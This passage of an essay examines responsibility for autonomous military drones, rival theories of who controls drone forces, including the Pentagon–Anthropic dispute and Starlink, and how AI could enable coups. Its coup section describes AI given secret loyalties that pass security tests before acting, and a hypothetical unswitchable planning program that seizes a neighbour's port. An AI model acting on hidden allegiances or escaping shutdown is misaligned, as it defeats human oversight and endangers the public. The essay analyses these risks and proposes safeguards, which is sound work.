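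The president would have a better defence if the software had given him false information, for example that the country holding Selin was about to attack, and he had ordered the seizure to prevent that attack. If he honestly believed the information, prosecutors might be unable to prove that he knew the facts that made his war unlawful. He would still deserve moral blame if he started a war without asking anyone to check it. This is the most realistic way for AI to weaken a leader's legal responsibility, though a false report from a spy can already do the same.

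A president who signs a long plan without reading it is in a similar position. If page 40 included an attack on a neighbouring country, he may not have had the knowledge that the crime requires, though the chief of staff who put it there did. The president would be to blame for handing his decision to the person or machine that wrote the plan.

The border patrol case comes closest to supporting the claim that autonomy relieves leaders of responsibility. There would be no crime of aggression, because nobody in the government wanted to attack the neighbour and a single raid is probably too small to count as a manifest violation of the UN Charter. The state might still owe compensation. The engineer was negligent in leaving out a ban on crossing the border, which is an obvious safeguard for an armed patrol. The minister is also to blame if she skipped the tests that would have exposed the flaw.

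Her responsibility depends on what she does the next morning. If she grounds the swarm, she answers only for supervising a weapon badly. If she notices that the spy flights have stopped and sends the swarm out again unchanged, she has accepted attacks on the neighbour as a way to keep its drones out. After enough such nights, she could be guilty of aggression, even though the strategy originally came from software.

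### Who keeps the responsibility, and who shares it

Leaders therefore don't lose responsibility for a war's goal just because the machines are autonomous. They remain responsible if they chose the goal, or if they learned what the machines were doing and could have stopped it but didn't. People who knowingly helped, such as the operator and the engineer, also share the blame, but this doesn't reduce the leaders' responsibility, just as two people who commit a murder together are each fully responsible for it.

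This would be in doubt only with a very different kind of machine. A government might, for example, give a planning program permanent command of its drones, order it to keep the country safe, and make it impossible for anyone to switch off, so that an enemy can't. Thirty years later, after all the ministers have died, the program might calculate that safety requires a neighbour's port, and seize it. In that case, no living person chose the war or could have stopped it. The ministers were reckless to give the program that power, but it would be a stretch to say that they planned this particular invasion.

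Even then, the program would share the blame only if it could have rejected its order for reasons of its own, which no known drone can do.

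## Which classes and groups control military drones

Presidents and ministers answer for the wars they choose, but other people may profit from those wars or be able to prevent them. Marxists hold that the class that owns a country's wealth stands behind whoever commands its army. Their argument, applied to drones, has three premises:

1. A swarm serves whoever commands it.
2. Whoever controls the state and the production of weapons commands the swarm.
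3. One class, the owners of capital, controls both.

If all three are true, swarms serve the owners of capital, meaning the people who own companies, factories and the money invested in them.

### Engels and Lenin on armed force

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, defended something like the second premise in *Anti-Dühring* (1878). The philosopher Eugen Dühring had argued that economic relations follow from political force, and gave the example of Robinson Crusoe enslaving Friday with a sword. Engels asked where Crusoe got the sword. He added that if Friday turned up one morning with a loaded revolver, Friday would give the orders and Crusoe would do the work. Engels concluded that force depends on weapons, and weapons depend on industry.

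The example works against Dühring but supports the second premise less well. Friday becomes the master because he holds the revolver, and the gunsmith who made it has no say in what happens on the island.

In *The State and Revolution*, written in the summer of 1917 between Russia's two revolutions, Vladimir Lenin described the state as an organ by which one class holds down another. He named the standing army and the police as its chief instruments and, following Engels, called them "special bodies of armed men". He also repeated Engels's exception that when two classes are almost evenly matched, the state can gain some independence from both, as Engels thought it had in Bismarck's Germany.

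### Three rival accounts

The American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the people at the top of the largest companies, the armed forces and the executive branch make the most important decisions in the United States. These people move between the three institutions and come to think alike. Mills avoided the term "ruling class" because it assumes that an economic class also rules politically, whereas he thought generals and politicians had power of their own.

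Theda Skocpol, another American sociologist, argued in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) that the state is more independent of the richest class. Officials want to keep order at home and compete with other states, and they may take money or men from that class to do it. A government could therefore build drones because it fears a neighbour, even if the richest class would rather pay lower taxes.

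Officially, civilians control the military in a democracy. Voters choose the government, the legislature pays for the army, and officers obey lawful orders even when they disagree with them. If this works, a swarm serves goals that voters can change at the next election.

The first premise is consistent with all four accounts if "serves" means "carries out the orders of". Known drones have no goals of their own, though one with a badly chosen score may work against its commander. But the premise is doubtful if "serves" means "benefits", since a president may order an invasion that ruins the country's factory owners. The conclusion requires this second meaning, so the argument needs evidence that the people who command drones act in the owners' interest. The best test is to look at who controls the orders, money, software, chips and communications that a drone force needs.

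### Orders and money in the United States

The president and the defence secretary command American military drones through officers, and Congress funds them. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", which presumably means some of the powers over equipment and careers that the Army and Navy have. Hegseth had already increased his control over purchasing in July, when he ordered the creation of a "direct reporting" manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

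Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind. An internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, tells the planners to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and to send President Trump a choice of commander by 7 January. It adds that if Congress doesn't pass a law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress still controls the budget, but the planners evidently expect to get much of what they want without new legislation.

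The people involved resemble Mills's elite. Owen West, who leads the planning, is a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who went on to run the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former senior executive at Uber, is setting up a related project on the future of warfare. Its three co-directors are Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Musk and Luckey run companies that could sell what the project recommends.

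Max Strasiser's appointment fits Mills's account less well. He shares the leadership of the planning team with West, but he is a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs, an enlisted rank far below the generals Mills had in mind. Seats on a project about future warfare give Musk and Luckey influence over what the Pentagon buys, but not command of a swarm, and Hegseth can dissolve the project or ignore it.

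### Who owns the makers

Ownership of the leading firms is more varied than the third premise implies. Anduril was still private in June 2025, when a funding round led by Peter Thiel's investment firm valued it at $30.5 billion. Palantir, which builds the Maven targeting system, is publicly traded, but special shares give its three founders close to half the votes. A trust whose members own no stake in Anthropic can elect most of the company's board. Nvidia's largest shareholders include index funds that hold the savings of millions of people.

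In Turkey, the Bayraktar family owns Baykar, the country's best-known drone maker, and one of the brothers who run it is married to President Erdoğan's daughter. In China, the state owns CETC, which tests truck-launched swarms.

Baykar fits Mills's theory well, because one family links the company to the presidency. CETC is hard to explain with a theory about private owners. A Marxist could reply, as the Yugoslav dissident Milovan Djilas argued in *The New Class* (1957), that officials who control state property are a ruling class. The theory would then fit China. But if "class" means whoever controls production and the state, the third premise is true by definition, and we can no longer learn anything about private wealth from it.

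### How Russia adopted its volunteers' drone

The Molniya, the cheap Russian drone whose AI-controlled version killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, began as a volunteer project. According to CSIS, small teams of civilian engineers assembled the first ones in garages, outside the official arms industry, and worked closely with soldiers at the front. Its use in combat was first reported in May 2024. The government then paid to expand production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge of it.

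The volunteers had skills and plywood but very little capital. Their design became important once the state chose it from hundreds of similar projects. The owners of at least one established company did less well. Kronshtadt, a private company that had advertised swarm technology since 2021, relied heavily on government contracts. CSIS reported that by August 2025 observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy, as its debts were mounting and its subcontractors were suing it.

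Companies fail even where owners are very powerful, so a single bankruptcy doesn't prove that owners lack power. ZALA Aero, which is linked to the Kalashnikov arms group, has prospered by selling to civilian and military customers. But in both cases the Kremlin decided which company succeeded, and it has since moved to place AI policy under a national headquarters that ranks above the ministries. Skocpol's account fits this better than the class argument, because the Russian state is fighting a war for its own reasons and gets its drones from whoever can supply them.

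### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is the clearest recent test of whether an AI company or the state decides how the military may use the company's AI. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes at length from the later court ruling.

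Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic were already tense over the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made officials worry that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

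On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on the 26th. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he accepted that the department "makes military decisions" and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, but objected that today's models aren't reliable enough to power them. He also pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by threatening both to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use emergency powers that treat its product as essential.

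The Pentagon and Anthropic said similar things about the uses themselves. DW reported that a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he also said the Pentagon would not "let ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides. A contract clause would have given Anthropic a say even if the Pentagon later changed its mind.

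In response, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

### What the courts have decided so far

Anthropic won its first case and lost the second. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, set aside one of the designations. Fortune reports that she found the government wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic.

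The other designation rests on a broader law from 2018, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. They also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

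Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any replacement supplier would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request still seemed to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Pentagon had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September.

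The White House has tried to stop other suppliers from doing the same. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump's June memorandum on military AI orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on. The memorandum also directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

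These events count against the third premise in its simplest form. If one class controlled both the state and production, the state would not ordinarily try to cut a leading AI company off from military business, at a cost the company puts in the billions of dollars. The owners also did not act together. If every leading AI company had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon could not have turned to another leading company.

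A Marxist could reasonably reply that companies always compete, and that a state that looks after owners in general will sometimes punish one of them. But this reply would fit equally well if the Pentagon had given in, because that too would have shown owners getting their way. To make the theory testable, Marxists would need to name something the state would never do to owners as a group, such as taking over the whole AI industry without compensation.

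### Starlink and the drones near Crimea

Communications offer better evidence of private power. SpaceX, which Musk controls, owns the satellite internet service Starlink. Ukrainian forces have relied on Starlink since the first days of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, including to steer drones.

In September 2022 Elon Musk, an unelected businessman, in effect decided that a Ukrainian naval attack would fail. Ukraine had sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones needed SpaceX's Starlink service to reach the fleet, but it didn't cover the area, and Musk refused an urgent request to turn it on. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first said that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but Isaacson later corrected this.

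Musk has also said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from offering service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn it on. If so, the government had final authority over the service but didn't use it. A second episode is harder to explain this way. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

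Governments have since gained more influence over Starlink. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023. Russia also used smuggled Starlink terminals, and CSIS reports that one version of the Molniya drone probably carried one. In early February 2026, SpaceX blocked unauthorised Russian terminals after the Ukrainian government asked for help.

Drones that select their own targets weaken this kind of private power. A V2U without a modem, for example, has no connection to lose. As autonomy spreads, the owner of a satellite network has less influence over a strike in progress, and whoever writes the drone's software and draws its target area has more.

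### Chips that cross the front

Engels would have expected the country that makes the best electronics to have a great advantage. American companies do dominate the supply of parts that Russian drones use for AI. CSIS examined 705 such components from recovered drones and found that companies headquartered in the United States supplied 69 percent of the memory, 57 percent of the processors and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9 percent of the total.

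This dominance hasn't given the United States control over the drones. Nvidia says it can't track its small Jetson Orin computers once resellers have bought them. The Insider reported that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile in August. Its markings dated it to March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons come through China.

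Like the gunsmith in the Crusoe story, Nvidia made something essential, the Jetson Orin, but has no say in how Russia uses it. The two halves of the second premise therefore don't always hold together, since a state can command drones without controlling the production of their most important parts. Control over production matters much more when the product needs a continuing service. SpaceX can turn off a Starlink terminal, and Anthropic can change the next version of Claude, but a Jetson Orin keeps working for whoever has it.

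### Which facts fit which theory

| What a drone force needs | Who holds it in 2026 | What limits them | Which account fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Presidents, ministers and officers | Elections, courts and legislatures where these work | Skocpol, or civilian control in a democracy |
| Money | Congress and the Pentagon in the United States, the Kremlin in Russia | Voters and lobbying in the United States, very little in Russia | Civilian control in the United States, Skocpol in Russia |
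| Software | Mostly private companies in the United States, companies and volunteers with state backing in Russia | The state can change suppliers or punish them | Skocpol, with some support for Mills |
| Chips | A few companies, many of them American | Export rules, which resellers evade | None of them well |
| Communications | SpaceX, for many drones in Ukraine | Contracts, sanctions law and drones that need no link | Mills |

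The class argument is stronger on who gets rich from drones, which the table doesn't cover. The founders and investors of the leading companies gain from almost any rise in military spending, whichever party is in power. They can lobby for that spending and hire retired officers, which gives them lasting influence over which weapons exist, though this falls well short of command over those weapons.

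Evidence about who controls military drones cannot establish whose interests a leader is trying to serve. Suppose the president of the country invading Selin says he is doing it for national security. Selin's port would also enrich the shipping companies that paid for his campaign, his generals want a victory, and most voters approve. Any of these four reasons could explain his decision. To choose between them, a historian would need to know what he would have done if the shipping companies had opposed the invasion, and perhaps the president doesn't know that himself. Secrecy makes the question harder. The public learned of the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, only after private talks had gone badly.

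### Why mass armies helped to win political rights

All these accounts, including Lenin's, assume that armed force consists of people. Rulers have needed large numbers of ordinary men to fight, and those men could ask for something in return or refuse to obey. If drones can replace most of them, ordinary men may lose this influence over their rulers.

The idea that military service brings political power goes back at least to Aristotle. He observed in the *Politics* that cavalry tends to go with oligarchy, because only the rich can keep horses, and that light infantry and navies, which depend on poorer men, go with democracy. In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski generalised this, arguing that societies tend to become more equal as a larger share of the population serves, because rulers have to keep more people willing to fight. He called this share the military participation ratio.

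Several cases support him. In 1918, after conscripting millions, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to many servicemen from 19. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after protesters asked why men old enough to be drafted for Vietnam were too young to vote.

Mass military service and political rights don't always go together. Prussia conscripted its men for a century while giving rich voters far more weight than poor ones, and the Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history but no free elections. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. Mass service probably helps people win rights where they can already organise, but they don't automatically lose those rights when armies shrink.

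Engels hoped that militarism would destroy itself by building mass armies. In *Anti-Dühring* he predicted that military competition would force governments to train the whole people to use arms, and that the people would one day turn those arms against their commanders. His prediction depends on armies needing a great many men, so it would not apply to a government that could fight with a few thousand technicians.

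### Petrograd in 1917 and Beijing in 1989

Soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, made such a choice in February 1917. On the 26th, by the calendar Russia then used, men of the Volynsky Regiment obeyed orders and fired on demonstrators, killing dozens. That night they agreed not to do it again. In the morning they killed their commander and went to persuade the neighbouring regiments to join them. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had mutinied, and within days the tsar abdicated.

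When China's leaders ordered the army to clear protesters from Beijing in 1989, enough soldiers obeyed to carry out the order. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men in. His superiors removed him, and he later spent years in prison. His army went in under other officers, together with troops from several other regions. On the night of 3 June they shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people.

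Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has to spread before it can stop a government. The soldiers in Petrograd lived in crowded barracks near the demonstrators and could walk to the next regiment. In Beijing, the leaders could replace the one general who refused and call on units from elsewhere.

Smaller crews are less likely to include someone who refuses an order. Swarmer's software cut the crew for a bombing attack from nine people to three. Suppose each person independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing to attack a crowd, and one refusal is enough to stop the attack. A crew of nine would carry out the attack in 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent, of cases, and a crew of three in 0.9³, or about 73 percent. If one officer could launch a fully autonomous swarm, the attack would go ahead in 90 percent of cases.

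In practice, refusals aren't independent, because people copy one another, as they did in Petrograd. This makes small crews even more useful to a ruler, who can select and isolate three loyal people much more easily than a loyal garrison.

### How a small group might seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. A person who wants to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and AI that could do those people's jobs would remove this obstacle. The argument concerns possible future AI that is more capable than people across a wide range of work, not the drones now in Ukraine.

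They describe three routes:

- **Open loyalty:** a head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one leader, so there is nobody left who might refuse.
- **Secret loyalty:** people who build the AI give it a hidden allegiance. Military robots could pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access:** a few officials or executives keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan, persuade and break into computers, until they are strong enough to seize power.

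The first route is probably the simplest because it needs no conspiracy among engineers. A president could replace soldiers with drones for good military reasons, and a later president could misuse the drones.

The second route is harder, because testers might find the hidden instructions, but it would be open to people who hold no office. The June memorandum on military AI bars companies from secretly modifying military systems, which makes it harder for an executive to add such instructions after delivery. But the same rule prevents a company from switching a system off if a president uses it against the public.

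Coups have often succeeded with a small force because the rest of the army stood aside. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers facing a coup mostly try to join whichever side they think will win, which is why plotters rush to the radio station to announce that they have already won. On this view, plotters might need only enough drones to convince other officers for a day that the coup will succeed, even if those drones could not defeat the army.

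### Crews, factories and strikes

One reply is that drones still need many people. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, according to CSIS, though this figure includes civilian aviation. It already has about 220 organisations making drone components and wants roughly 200 more. One volunteer network, Project Archangel, has set up training centres in about 20 Russian cities and occupied parts of Ukraine.

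Policing a city would also take more work than a single raid. If each quadcopter can fly for half an hour, a ruler who wants 1,000 of them over the capital at all times needs 48,000 launches a day. If a technician can land, recharge and relaunch ten drones an hour over an eight-hour shift, that takes 600 technicians a day, not counting the people who repair the drones or guard the batteries.

Six hundred people could still refuse, but they are far fewer than the force China's leaders sent into Beijing. They could also work outside the city and never meet the people below the drones. The reply therefore shows that rulers will still need some people, but not that they will need enough of them, or the kind who are likely to refuse.

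Rulers may depend on workers outside the army for longer than they depend on soldiers. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed the politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled, but workers across Germany went on strike and many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days, even though his soldiers had obeyed him. A swarm could fire on strikers, but it couldn't run the trains or the tax office. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar could answer that AI might eventually do that work too. That would take far more than drones, and probably long enough for people to notice.

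### Cheap drones in the hands of rebels

Another reply is that drones also arm the people rulers fear. George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that expensive, complex weapons such as tanks and bombers favour despotism, while cheap, simple ones such as rifles and longbows give ordinary people a chance. Hegseth named the project to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command after the Battle of Agincourt, where longbows helped the English win, because he expects cheap weapons to beat expensive ones.

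The prices support optimists who cite Orwell's argument that cheap, simple weapons help the weak. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, while estimates for the more sophisticated Lancet are around $50,000. At those prices, a rebel group with $300,000 could buy a thousand Molniyas or six Lancets. The foam and plywood used in the Molniya are easy to find almost anywhere.

Rebels have used this advantage. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance groups dropped bombs from commercial drones and helped drive soldiers out of many bases. In Syria, rebels used drones they had built in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

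But Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as there is no answer to it. Myanmar's army bought jammers and large numbers of drones from China, and by 2025 the resistance had lost much of its lead. Governments can buy more of everything, train more people and block parts at the border. Autonomy could help either side, since a drone that needs no radio link also gets past a government's jammers. The small team of freelancers in Russia who used Claude to write swarm software suggests that the necessary skills are spreading beyond states.

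Even if cheap drones make it harder for a ruler to control a country, they don't protect elections or courts. An armed population and a government with swarms could end up in a long civil war, as in Myanmar, rather than in a democracy.

### Keeping command out of a few hands

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose measures against each route. AI companies should have rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, and apply them even to their own executives and to governments. Outside experts should check AI systems for secret loyalties. Several independent institutions should have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group can keep them to itself. Governments should buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a hidden instruction from one company doesn't reach the whole army.

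The Pentagon can already buy from several suppliers, and its move away from Anthropic shows that it can replace one within months. But having several suppliers protects against a disloyal company, not a disloyal president, especially if companies must accept every lawful use to sell to the government.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that designers build AI agents, especially those that work for the state, to refuse clearly illegal orders, much as a soldier must refuse to shoot prisoners. A drone built this way might refuse to attack an unarmed crowd in its own country's capital.

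In a coup, both sides usually claim to be the lawful government, so a drone designed to refuse illegal orders would first have to determine who is president. Armies also fear that such a weapon may refuse at the wrong moment. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

A simpler safeguard leaves the judgment to people. A country could require several officials from different institutions, each with a separate electronic key, to approve any use of an armed swarm over its own territory. Nuclear forces have long used a similar two-person rule, under which nobody can arm a weapon alone.

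Suppose there are five keyholders, and a plotter has a 30 percent chance of winning over each one. The plot succeeds about 16 percent of the time if a launch requires three keys, and about 3 percent of the time if it requires four. But in a real invasion, officials may be dead or out of contact. If each has a 90 percent chance of being available, requiring three keys blocks a legitimate launch less than 1 percent of the time, while requiring four blocks it about 8 percent of the time. A government might reasonably require four keys for launches in its own cities and fewer for launches at its borders.

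Keys help only if the drones can't fly without them and the keyholders don't all depend on the same person. A president who can dismiss four of the five keyholders also controls their keys, so at least some keys should belong to people outside the executive, such as judges or opposition leaders in parliament. The country would also have to divide its drones among more than one command and keep enough human soldiers outside those commands to make the outcome of a coup uncertain.
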